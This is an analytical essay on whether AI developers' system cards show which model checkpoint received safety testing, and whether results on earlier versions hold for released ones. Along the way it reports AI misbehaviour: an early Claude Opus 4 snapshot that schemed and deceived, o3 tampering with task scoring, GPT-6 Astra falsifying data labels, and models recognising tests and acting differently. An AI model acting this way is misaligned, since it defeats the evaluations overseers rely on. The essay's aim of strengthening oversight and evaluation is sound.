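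The framework also called for OpenAI to test base models and versions with extra training for a particular kind of misuse, to measure the risk before safeguards. OpenAI would then test models with their safeguards in place. Stein-Perlman's summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* describes the same scheme. The framework did not require OpenAI to test the exact version it would release.

The framework allowed OpenAI to deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of Medium or below. The released o1 had no preparedness score of its own, so on a strict reading, OpenAI breached this rule. One of the framework's worked examples supports this reading. In it, the company keeps evaluating a model through the rest of its development, and an outside audit confirms the result before release. But the example is only an illustration, and OpenAI never defined a "model" as a single checkpoint. It could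 reasonably argue that the near-final checkpoint and the release version were the same model for this purpose.

A short round of post-training probably did not double o1's effective compute, so the numerical trigger is unlikely to have applied, though OpenAI published no figure. OpenAI's promise to catch any "non-trivial capability change" is harder to satisfy, because the later model was better at following instructions. OpenAI had blamed poor instruction following for most of a gap that reached 12 percentage points on the collegiate challenges. If that explanation is right, better instruction following should raise the scores noticeably, which would be hard to call a trivial change.

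OpenAI could still argue that the change was trivial for the risk level, even if it wasn't for the scores. The ratings give this argument some support. A cybersecurity rating of Medium would not have blocked the release, because o1 was already Medium overall. The framework would have forbidden deployment only if the late training had raised cybersecurity or autonomy by two levels, or persuasion or weapons by one. In weapons design, experts had tried 34 scenarios with a version that lacked the safety training, and rated 22 of them Medium, 12 Low and none High. Better formatting seems unlikely to have turned those results into a High rating.

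This makes the release decision easier to defend than the documentation. Even so, a wrong rating below High could have affected the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards against weapons and persuasion risks because those categories were rated Medium, and it might have done the same for cybersecurity if that had also been rated Medium.

OpenAI had also promised to test specially trained versions, and it may not have done so for hacking. It wrote that it had used custom training "where relevant", but its account of the hacking tests mentions tools and repeated attempts and no such training, and the scores it discusses come from the version with safeguards. If OpenAI never tested a version trained for hacking, it fell short of its own description of a worst-case test, whichever checkpoint it started from. Such training might well have corrected the formatting problem,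 and the scores would then have depended less on the choice of checkpoint.

OpenAI's choice of checkpoint looks more like a use of the discretion the framework allowed than a clear breach of it. The framework let OpenAI decide what counted as a non-trivial change and did not require it to publish its reasons or name the tested version. Outsiders learned which checkpoint OpenAI had used for the risk tests only from one sentence in the card, an employee's posts and a note that appeared after the next version was on sale.

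## How later system cards identify the version tested

OpenAI named the checkpoints from the start in the system card for o3-mini, the next model in the o1 series. It released o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, six weeks after the note about o1. OpenAI (2025) listed "o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint" and the launched checkpoint, which had the same base model and some small post-training improvements. External red teaming and two persuasion tests involving people used the near-final checkpoint. The other tests, including those for hacking and weapons, used the launched one. For o1, OpenAI had run the hacking and weapons tests on a near-final version.

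OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the risk recommendations based on the earlier checkpoint "remain valid" for the released one. It had used similar words about o1, and again it did not explain in the note how it reached this conclusion.

Less depended on the conclusion this time. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, opened the near-final checkpoint of o3-mini to jailbreakers on 4 January, almost four weeks before launch. On average they succeeded in 3.6% of attempts, compared with 1.9% for o1 and 4.0% for GPT-4o. Late training could have changed that figure, but OpenAI also ran its own jailbreak tests on the launched version, which would probably have revealed a large drop in resistance. The possible effect of late training matters more for the persuasion results, because o3-mini was rated Medium and a High rating would have barred its release.

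OpenAI's statement that all its other tests used the final model is not strictly true. The Safety Advisory Group based its ratings on a research-only version trained not to refuse requests. It then gave the release version the same ratings, to be cautious.

The next card, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), covered a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports. According to the card, OpenAI ran the preparedness tests on a research-only variant and on "the final launched deep research model". This identifies the tested versions clearly, but OpenAI added that scores in production might vary with "final parameters" and other factors. A final model's parameters should not change, so OpenAI may have meant settings such as the length of answers, or may have copied the caveat from an earlier card.

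Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that had extra training for browsing. OpenAI did not release o3 under its own name until April, so customers were using the early version at least seven weeks before the company published a card for o3. The early version was the first OpenAI model rated Medium for cybersecurity.

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI (2025) published one for GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. The company ran automated tests throughout training and on "early post-trained checkpoints", then ran a final automated sweep on the launched model. But it labelled its hacking scores only "GPT-4.5 (post-mitigation)", so readers have to assume they came from the final sweep. Knowing which version was tested mattered less than it did for o1, because OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model and the model did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most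 preparedness tests.

### The Financial Times report and the o3 card

On 11 April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some people testing o3 had less than a week, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the article, and Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduces it.

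Criddle also reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints, then updated those checkpoints to improve performance and capabilities. A former member of its technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the same objection and reply.

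Neither side's statement fits all of OpenAI's system cards. The criticism is accurate for o1's preparedness tests and for much of the outside testing, but OpenAI ran most of its o3-mini tests on the launched checkpoint. Criddle did not report how often the company relied on earlier versions. OpenAI's reply is hard to accept for o1. The company had blamed weak instruction following for most of the model's deficit on the hacking tests, and later training improved it. The checkpoints are therefore not identical for the purpose of a hacking test, even if most users would never notice the difference.

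Criddle also reported that OpenAI had promised to test versions customised for misuse, for example with extra training in virology, but had done so only in a limited way, by fine-tuning an older and less capable model. The Decoder identifies that model as GPT-4o, which the o3-mini card mentions in connection with one biological task. Testing a fine-tuned GPT-4o reveals little about what an attacker could get from o3-mini, even if the tested o3-mini matches the released one exactly. OpenAI said there was no agreed recipe for such fine-tuning, and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do.

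OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the following week, in its first launch under the revised framework. (Its website now wrongly dates the system card to March 2024.) OpenAI had tested "intermediate post-trained checkpoints" and then run a final automated sweep on "the launch candidates". For GPT-4.5, it had described the sweep as covering "the launched model". The launch candidates may well have been released without further changes, but the newer wording does not establish that they were.

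OpenAI's o3 system card labelled some results as coming from a helpful-only version and others as coming from a launch candidate. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates refused all the questions about operational planning. Without the labels, a reader could mistake the refusals for a lack of capability.

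The red teamers who tested o3 and o4-mini with images received several checkpoints of each model over the testing period, and OpenAI grouped their ratings together, which makes it less clear which version the results describe. If an early checkpoint gave many unsafe answers and a later one gave few, the combined rating would not be accurate for either.

By the time of these later system cards, OpenAI routinely ran quick automated tests on the final or nearly final model, while tests that needed people often used an earlier version. The automated tests can reveal a sudden jump in scores, but they can't repeat a persuasion study with human participants or several days of expert probing.

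### Anthropic's snapshots and the Claude Opus 4 case

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model as it develops. An early snapshot can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as happened with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It said that the snapshot had followed harmful instructions in its system prompt too readily, and that later training had largely corrected the fault.

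The late training affected the two models very differently. It probably improved o1's hacking ability, so the earlier test scores understated it. In Opus 4, Apollo measured a tendency to deceive, which safety training can reduce without removing the knowledge behind it. Apollo's finding was out of date for the released model, but it was a timely warning about a version that already existed inside Anthropic. Apollo had found the problem independently, but the only evidence that it had been fixed came from Anthropic.

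Anthropic's more recent cards still leave some doubt about versions. They contain conflicting statements about which snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1 was tested, as well as labelling errors. A day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Fable and Mythos share their parameters, so that mistake did not involve the wrong checkpoint, but it could mislead readers about which safeguards were active during a test. Anthropic listed these corrections in public changelogs, whereas readers of the o1 card got no comparable notice in its first two weeks.

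### Google and the Future of Life Institute's evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. For its winter 2025 index, its staff recorded whether the final round of safety evaluations used the released version of each company's flagship model. They recorded that it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and apparently Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

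There is no such entry for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this leaves open whether Google tested a different version. This matters because the model had crossed the alert threshold for one level of help with cyberattacks, though Google concluded that it had not reached the level itself. How much of the safety buffer remained depends partly on how much the model changed after the test.

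The positive entries are weaker evidence than they look. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents xAI's claim that the versions matched alongside the company's reply to a survey. In that reply, xAI also said that outsiders had tested its model, but did not name them. The entries also cover only the "final rounds" of testing. A company could truthfully report that the versions matched if it ran a final automated sweep on the release version but had done all its slower studies months earlier.

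Testing the same version that is released also doesn't show that the tests were good. In the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers gave xAI a D- and Z.ai an F for risk assessment. Google, which had no entry about matching versions six months earlier, received a C+, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. This was the highest grade in that category. None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to whether a company tested the version it released.

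### The cards of autumn 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, describes the version tested differently for different groups. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" and Gray Swan a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". OpenAI built some of its own alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so those presumably ran on the finished model.

Anthropic had also used the word "representative" two days earlier, for the snapshot that its human testers received. In both cards, that description would need support from a comparison between versions. OpenAI gives no such comparison alongside Apollo's results and does not describe the training that came after the version Apollo tested.

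GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, and SecureBio's report on it is much more specific about versions than either September card, because it separates results for early variants from results for the updated launch candidates. The report came four days before the launch, so the tested candidates match the released model only if OpenAI made no changes in that time.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, differ only in their safeguards. A capability score from Mythos with loose filters is therefore good evidence of what both products could do if the filters failed, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary Fable user can obtain.

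| Model | Versions identified | Which tests used them | Basis for relying on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Near-final and launched checkpoints | Red teaming and two persuasion tests on the near-final one; most others on the launched one | Small changes in post-training |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Research-only variant and launched model | Preparedness tests on both | Not needed for these tests |
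| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Early post-trained checkpoints and launched model | Automated tests on both; METR's tests on an earlier checkpoint | Final automated sweep |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Intermediate checkpoints, helpful-only versions and launch candidates | Automated tests on all of these; METR's tests on earlier checkpoints | Final automated sweep |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Early snapshot | Apollo's deception tests | None: Anthropic said later training had largely fixed the fault |
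| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Final snapshot and earlier helpful-only snapshot | Several biological and chemical tests on the earlier one | Human testers' snapshot called "representative" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Near-final version and safeguards-enabled checkpoint | Apollo's tests on the near-final one; Gray Swan's on the other | Apollo's version called "representative" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Early variants and updated launch candidates | SecureBio's biosecurity tests on both | New tests on the updated candidates |

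The o3-mini card is still the most useful example for other cards to follow. It gives few reasons, but it briefly states which checkpoint produced nearly every result. OpenAI did this for a small model in January 2025, so technical difficulty can't explain why later cards are vaguer.

A card may also leave out a product. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which the company sold under the same version number.

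### What outside testers receive

To finish by launch, outside testers usually need access before the final model exists. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and ran quick experiments with agent software tuned for o1. It worked on earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, although OpenAI says it also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates. OpenAI gave the American and British institutes early access to both models too. Both institutes tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one also tested chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

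METR found that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half. It also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to speed up a program, but in 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. Late post-training can change such behaviour, so the 1% figure may not hold for the released o3, but the cheating is still a useful warning about how the model was trained.

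More time would have helped some testers more than a later checkpoint. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Testing the exact release version for the same three days would not have fixed either problem.

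For some companies, outsiders see only part of the process. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence on Google, external evaluators handed over their analyses and raw data, and Google's own experts then rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. The evaluators do not control how Google describes the version they tested, though this arrangement may still produce a good assessment.

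Governments are sometimes involved without necessarily testing a particular checkpoint. Before launching the GPT-5.6 models in 2026, OpenAI showed the American government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, and it kept testing during this limited preview. A staged launch gives a company time to test the exact version its first customers are using. The model can also change between its first release and its general release, so a system card should specify which release it covers.

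### Whether a reader can check the match

Readers of a system card generally can't verify that the tested and released versions match. They can compare the names and dates in the card with those in outside reports, and sometimes find contradictions, as they did with o1. But a matching name is weak evidence, because companies often keep a model's name when they update it.

A model's scores can differ between OpenAI's system cards even when its name stays the same. On the StrongReject jailbreak test, OpenAI gave o1 a score of 0.72 in December 2024 and 0.87 in the GPT-4.5 card two months later. OpenAI may have tested an updated o1 or changed how it ran the test. It warned in the o3-mini card that scores for models already on sale came from their latest versions, and gave a similar warning in the GPT-6 Astra card. A new model can therefore appear to have fallen behind an older one because the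 older one has improved since its release.

Some of the labels are probably wrong. On a test of factual accuracy about people, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a score of 0.50 in the deep research card and 0.28 in the GPT-4.5 card two days later. The o3-mini table lists almost the same score as the lower one, 28.4%, for the smaller GPT-4o mini, although the accompanying text refers to GPT-4o. OpenAI most likely copied the smaller model's result into the GPT-4o column of the GPT-4.5 card. This score didn't matter for safety, but a similar mistake in a hacking score would be just as hard for outsiders to detect.

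Companies could make it easier to check that the model in use is the one that was tested by publishing a cryptographic hash of the tested parameters. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice it changes if even one number in the file changes. An auditor with access to the company's servers could compute the hash of the model in use and compare it with the published one. Customers could do this only if the company also published the parameters.

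Readers need to know the settings used in a test as well as the checkpoint, because the same checkpoint can perform differently at different settings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's headline scores for Astra were the best achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and might differ slightly from those of the models in ChatGPT. Using the best-scoring setting makes sense for a danger test, since an attacker would do the same.

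Outside testers could confirm that the tested model matches the released one if companies gave them the final model and let them report on it freely. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, a model with public parameters, and disclosed a limit on what it could report. OpenAI reviewed METR's text before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. The passage concerned how OpenAI had followed up on METR's request for clear criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds. METR removed it and wrote that its conclusions had not changed.

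## When a result on an earlier checkpoint holds for the release version

A company that releases a later checkpoint than the one it tested relies on three claims, whether or not it publishes them. They are that the tested version scored below the danger level, that later training added no more than a known amount of ability, and that the testers drew out as much ability as anyone could draw out of the release version. If all three are true, the release version is below the danger level too.

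*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to structured arguments that an AI system is safe, describes the inability argument, which holds that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Two of its premises are that the system fails at tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, even after fine-tuning on them, and that it will keep failing as it learns or people modify it during deployment. A company that tests a near-final checkpoint also needs the second premise to hold during the weeks before launch.

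### The margin for later gains

As an inequality, the argument looks like this:

$$\text{score} + \text{later gain} + \text{sampling error} < \text{threshold}$$

The later gain is the largest one that the company cannot rule out, which may be well above the gain it expects.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can solve 50% of a certain kind of hacking task, and its near-final checkpoint solves 30 out of 100. At 95% confidence, the sampling error is about 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 9 points, so the checkpoint's true success rate could be as high as 39%. That leaves 11 points for later gains. The result carries over to the release version if the company can show that the remaining training adds at most 8 points, but not if the training might add 15. Even in that case, the release version may well be safe.

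The error and margin depend heavily on the number of tasks. At the same 30% score, 400 tasks would reduce the error to 4.5 points and increase the margin to 15.5, while 25 tasks would give an error of 18 points and a margin of 2. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, so ten variants of each of ten puzzles would have a larger error than a hundred unrelated puzzles.

The inequality has no term for weak elicitation. If poor prompting lowered the score by 10 points in the example, the real margin would be 1 point. OpenAI attributed most of o1's hacking deficit, which reached 12 points, to poor instruction following. That deficit is larger than the margin in the example. A company has to count an improvement in instruction following as either better elicitation or a later gain.

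The threshold also has to be a score on the same test. Anthropic's decision about novel biological weapons rested mostly on expert judgement, so there was no number to subtract from. Even a precise score is only indirect evidence of ability. Outside reviewers raised this problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own goals. The reviewers set out a counter-case, a deliberately opposed argument. One objection in it is that the tests observe behaviour on particular tasks, while the safety claim is that the models lack a dangerous ability. Another is that the boundaries of the tested system were unclear, because a deployed model may have tools and accumulated context that the tested one lacked. A company could therefore test the same parameters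 it releases and still be wrong about what the product can do.

### Whether an unchanged base model means little change

OpenAI pointed out in its notes on o1 and o3-mini that the near-final and released checkpoints shared a base model. This would be a strong reason to expect little change between them if nearly all of a model's ability came from pre-training.

A result on an earlier checkpoint may not hold for the release version, because techniques applied after a model's initial training can greatly improve it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews such techniques and estimates how much more training computation it would have taken to reach the same score without each one. If an improved model matches an ordinary one trained with five times the computation, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Most of the techniques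 that could be measured had gains above 5, and some above 20, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. This took about 0.1% of the original computation, and afterwards the model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks.

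These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and could often calculate only a lower bound. The gains also varied enormously between tests. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Most of these techniques gave a model something it had lacked entirely, whereas a near-final checkpoint in 2026 has already had most of its post-training, so the last few weeks of it should usually add much less.

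More recent figures confirm that post-training greatly affects a model's capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits tied partly to pre-training loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

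Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, compared open models with their base versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A base model doesn't follow chat instructions, so they gave it the first three steps of another model's work and had it continue the log. The base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 succeeded in 37.7% of runs, compared with 74.0% for the post-trained version. The post-trained version ran on different test software, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

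Much of that difference was in reliability. MiMo's base model submitted an empty fix in 35% of runs, compared with fewer than 2% for the post-trained model. After a failed test, the post-trained model was about twice as likely to make another valid edit. Late training seems to have corrected a similar fault in o1, so a company shouldn't dismiss better formatting as cosmetic when its dangerous-capability test requires a long series of correct commands.

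| Versions compared | Test | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1, nearly equal loss | Anthropic's capability index | 127 | 142.5 | Faisal |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, nearly equal loss | Anthropic's capability index | 130 | 140 | Faisal |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base and post-trained | SWE-bench Verified | 34.2% | 49.4% | Qin and colleagues |
| MiMo-V2.5, base and post-trained | SWE-bench Verified | 37.7% | 74.0% | Qin and colleagues |

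These comparisons cover whole stages of training or successive products, not just the last weeks before a launch, so they can't be used to estimate o1's missing gain. But they show that a company's claim of "same base model" is very weak evidence of a small change unless the company also says how much post-training came later and what kind.

However, PulseAugur's *METR measures GPT-4 post-training enhancements* reports that when METR tried to improve agents built on GPT-4 after OpenAI had finished its own post-training, it got only small gains that could have been chance. METR suggested that large improvements may be hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. If so, a result is more likely to hold for the release version if the checkpoint tested has already had that training.

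Two checkpoints can both be called "base models" and still differ greatly in capability, because pre-training now has stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, tested successive checkpoints after giving each nearly the same short fine-tuning. The score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 35.8% at the end of general pre-training to 74.1% at the end of the next stage, mid-training. (The final checkpoint had three passes over the fine-tuning data and the others had two, which probably helped it a little.) Scores on some benchmarks fell between checkpoints, so a company can't assume that the latest version is the most capable at everything.

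### How far more reinforcement learning could raise a score

For training that continues along the same lines, a company may be able to forecast the gain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate *R* as the computation *C* spent on reinforcement learning increases:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

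*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling that the rate approaches, *C*mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Curves fitted to the early part of the training runs closely matched the final results when extrapolated.

In the invented example, suppose the fitted curve starts at 0%, has a ceiling of 60% and an exponent of 1, and reaches its midpoint at the tested checkpoint, which scored 30%. Doubling the computation would raise the score to 40%, a gain of 10 points, just within the 11-point margin. Tripling it would raise the score to 45%, a gain of 15 points, which exceeds the margin. The company could therefore promise to stop at twice the computation, or to test again if it went further. In practice it should set a lower limit, because the fitted curve also has some error.

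The curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. If the developers add new hacking exercises to the training data in the final month, the old curve is no longer much use. A curve for mathematics problems may also be a poor guide to performance in virology.

If scores have not levelled off, the size of the late gain depends on how much training came before. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce steady "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds 5 points, then going from 4,000 to 4,400 adds only about 0.7. A short final round of training with the same method is therefore much less worrying than the same number of steps near the beginning.

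Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's published benchmark results. He estimates that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. This supports capping later training to limit gains, but it also means that giving the model longer to think can matter more than a few more weeks of training.

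Testers can anticipate some of the improvement from later training by giving the earlier checkpoint many attempts at each task. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning contributes more directly to success on a single attempt, while success within several attempts depends more on the scale of pre-training. A model that succeeds once in eight tries can already find the solution, and later training may make it do so reliably.

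Qin and colleagues' results show that treating a base model's score within eight attempts as an upper bound on the post-trained version's score is useful but not safe to rely on alone. Qwen's base model solved 56.2% of the tasks within eight attempts, more than the 49.4% its post-trained version solved on a single attempt. MiMo's base model solved 59.4% within eight attempts, but its post-trained version solved 74.0%, so a company using this method would have set the upper bound almost 15 points too low.

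### Refusals, honesty and awareness of being tested

An earlier checkpoint's result can be treated as a minimum for the release version only when it measures an ability, because further training usually increases abilities. Further training can make a model more or less likely to refuse, tell the truth or behave differently when tested, so an early result for these behaviors may overstate or understate the risk. If Anthropic's account of the later training is right, the results from the deceptive early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 overstated the risk of the release version.

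The open model OLMo 3 is unusually helpful for studying this because its developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. In *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave those checkpoints 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under test. About 1.2% of the reasoning texts did so at the end of pre-training. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It dropped sharply after preference training, which teaches the model to favour one answer over another, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning.

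The released models OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Earlier work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that this extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned a test. Both versions have the same base model and training data, so a developer could easily have called the change incremental.

Test awareness probably had a modest effect on the safety score. Goodfire and the institute found that models mentioned a test in about 3–6% of answers, and that they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the rest. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the average refusal rate by only about 1 point (0.06 × 18). If the same gap held for a model that mentioned a test in half its answers, the average would rise by 9 points, and testers could be badly misled.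 The gap also partly reflects the questions, because models would often refuse requests that look like tests anyway. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same question, reinforcement learning still seemed to increase the effect, but the results varied a lot between checkpoints. They caution that frontier models are trained quite differently from OLMo.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which reasoning about a test made models take fewer covert actions, so part of an apparent safety gain may come from the model recognising the test. In other experiments, models given synthetic documents about how tests are designed scored as safer without mentioning a test, so counting such mentions would have missed the change.

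One ability can also change during training while another stays the same. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well OLMo 3 judged sources over the course of post-training. The model's ability to tell a coherent description of a research method from an incoherent one rose from 0.44 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale, after a dip during preference training, while its ability to spot made-up statistics stayed close to zero throughout. A rerun that found no change in the second ability would therefore have given no evidence about the first.

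*Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training persisted when agents were later trained for helpfulness. It tested them in a simulated environment where one model acts, another simulates the results and a third grades the agent for safety and helpfulness. This result makes it less likely that every late update undoes a model's refusals, but the Opus 4 and OLMo cases are enough to show that a company should measure behaviour on the version it releases.

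Researchers may eventually be able to predict such changes. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Honesty does not yet have an equivalent of the 11-point margin.

### When a different version is the better one to test

Testing a low-refusal variant usually gives a better estimate of what the release version can do than testing the release version itself, because refusals can hide a model's abilities.

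A company can avoid the checkpoint problem by making this variant from the release version. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers two ways to do this. One is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliant answers until it stops refusing. The other is refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. The toolkit then measures accuracy, refusals and writing quality so that testers can check whether the procedure has damaged the model. If it has, a low score may reflect the damage instead of a lack of ability.

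Extra elicitation can also make an earlier checkpoint a stricter test. If testers fine-tune a near-final checkpoint on tasks that closely resemble the dangerous ones, it may score higher than the release version does with ordinary prompts, because the fine-tuning has already produced some of the gain that later training would bring. A low score is reassuring only if the remaining training raises the score less than the testers' fine-tuning did, and a small safety team's few days of work may not match the developers' weeks of training.

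An early version may also reveal more about deception. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about the tests, rewards or oversight behind a task "metagaming". It recommends studying this throughout training, because the model may later stop putting such reasoning into words. Testers who saw only the release version could then find nothing suspicious in its reasoning and be unable to tell that an earlier version had discussed the test openly. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of tests and training (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

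If tests show by a comfortable margin that the low-refusal version can't do anything dangerous, whether the release version refuses seems to hardly matter for the release decision. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that a good result either with or without safeguards may be enough to justify a release, but recommends publishing both results. Refusal rates for a harmless model help people judge whether the safeguards will still work when its successor is dangerous, and tests without safeguards help them plan for safeguard failures.

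### What would justify carrying a result over

The most direct evidence that an earlier result still holds is a short retest of the release version. If the company can repeat the whole dangerous-capability test, it no longer needs to argue that the earlier result carries over. More often, the original test was a slow study with human participants, and the company runs a set of automated tasks on the release version instead. Those tasks have to be sensitive to the ability that the study measured.

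General benchmarks may not show whether a model has gained a dangerous capability since an earlier checkpoint. During the last third of one stage of pre-training, Qin and colleagues' own model improved by 4.35 points at fixing software, while its average on conventional benchmarks rose by only 0.09 points. A company that looked only at the conventional average would have missed the improvement. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models may do equally well on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow, dangerous field. It also advises developers to avoid benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum, since these leave little room for a gain to appear.

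A rerun also needs enough tasks. In the invented example, the company has to rule out a gain of more than 11 points. If it runs 100 new tasks on each version and both score about 30%, the uncertainty about the difference is almost 13 points, so even identical scores would not rule out a gain that large. Using the same tasks for both versions and comparing the results task by task usually reduces the uncertainty, and so does using more tasks.

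*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger comparison of small models before and after they were trained to judge which problems they could solve. With 500 to 700 questions in each comparison, the researchers could rule out overall shifts of more than about 2 to 3 points in which questions the models could solve. They also tested 4,848 pairings of a question and a trained model, with 32 attempts per checkpoint, and found a change in 32 pairings, all in coding. They warn that finding no change on a question does not prove the two success rates are equal. A system card that reports "no significant difference" should therefore also state how large a difference the test could have detected.

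The test settings also have to match. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how developers manage reinforcement learning, recommends controlling the test configuration and checking that results are reproducible before accepting a new version. If the prompts, tools or time limits change along with the checkpoint, evaluators can't tell which change affected the score.

When there is no time to rerun a test on the release version, a record of past models can help. Suppose a company has measured the gap between the near-final and released checkpoints of ten earlier models, and the largest gap was 6 points. If the next model is similar to those ten, the chance that its gap will be larger than any of theirs is 1 in 11. This estimate is useful, but a 1 in 11 chance is not negligible when the harm could be catastrophic, and the estimate doesn't show how much larger the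 gap might be. The record also loses its value when the company changes its training method. OpenAI could have started such a record with o1 and o3-mini, since it had identified the near-final and released checkpoints of both models.

The remaining option is for the company to set a limit on later training before it has the test results. A limit on computation alone would be too weak, because Davidson and colleagues found large gains from fine-tuning that used well under 1% of the computation of the original training. A better limit would also specify the training data, the method, and the largest gain the company expects from them. The company would have to test again if it exceeded the limit or added something new, such as training with a new tool.

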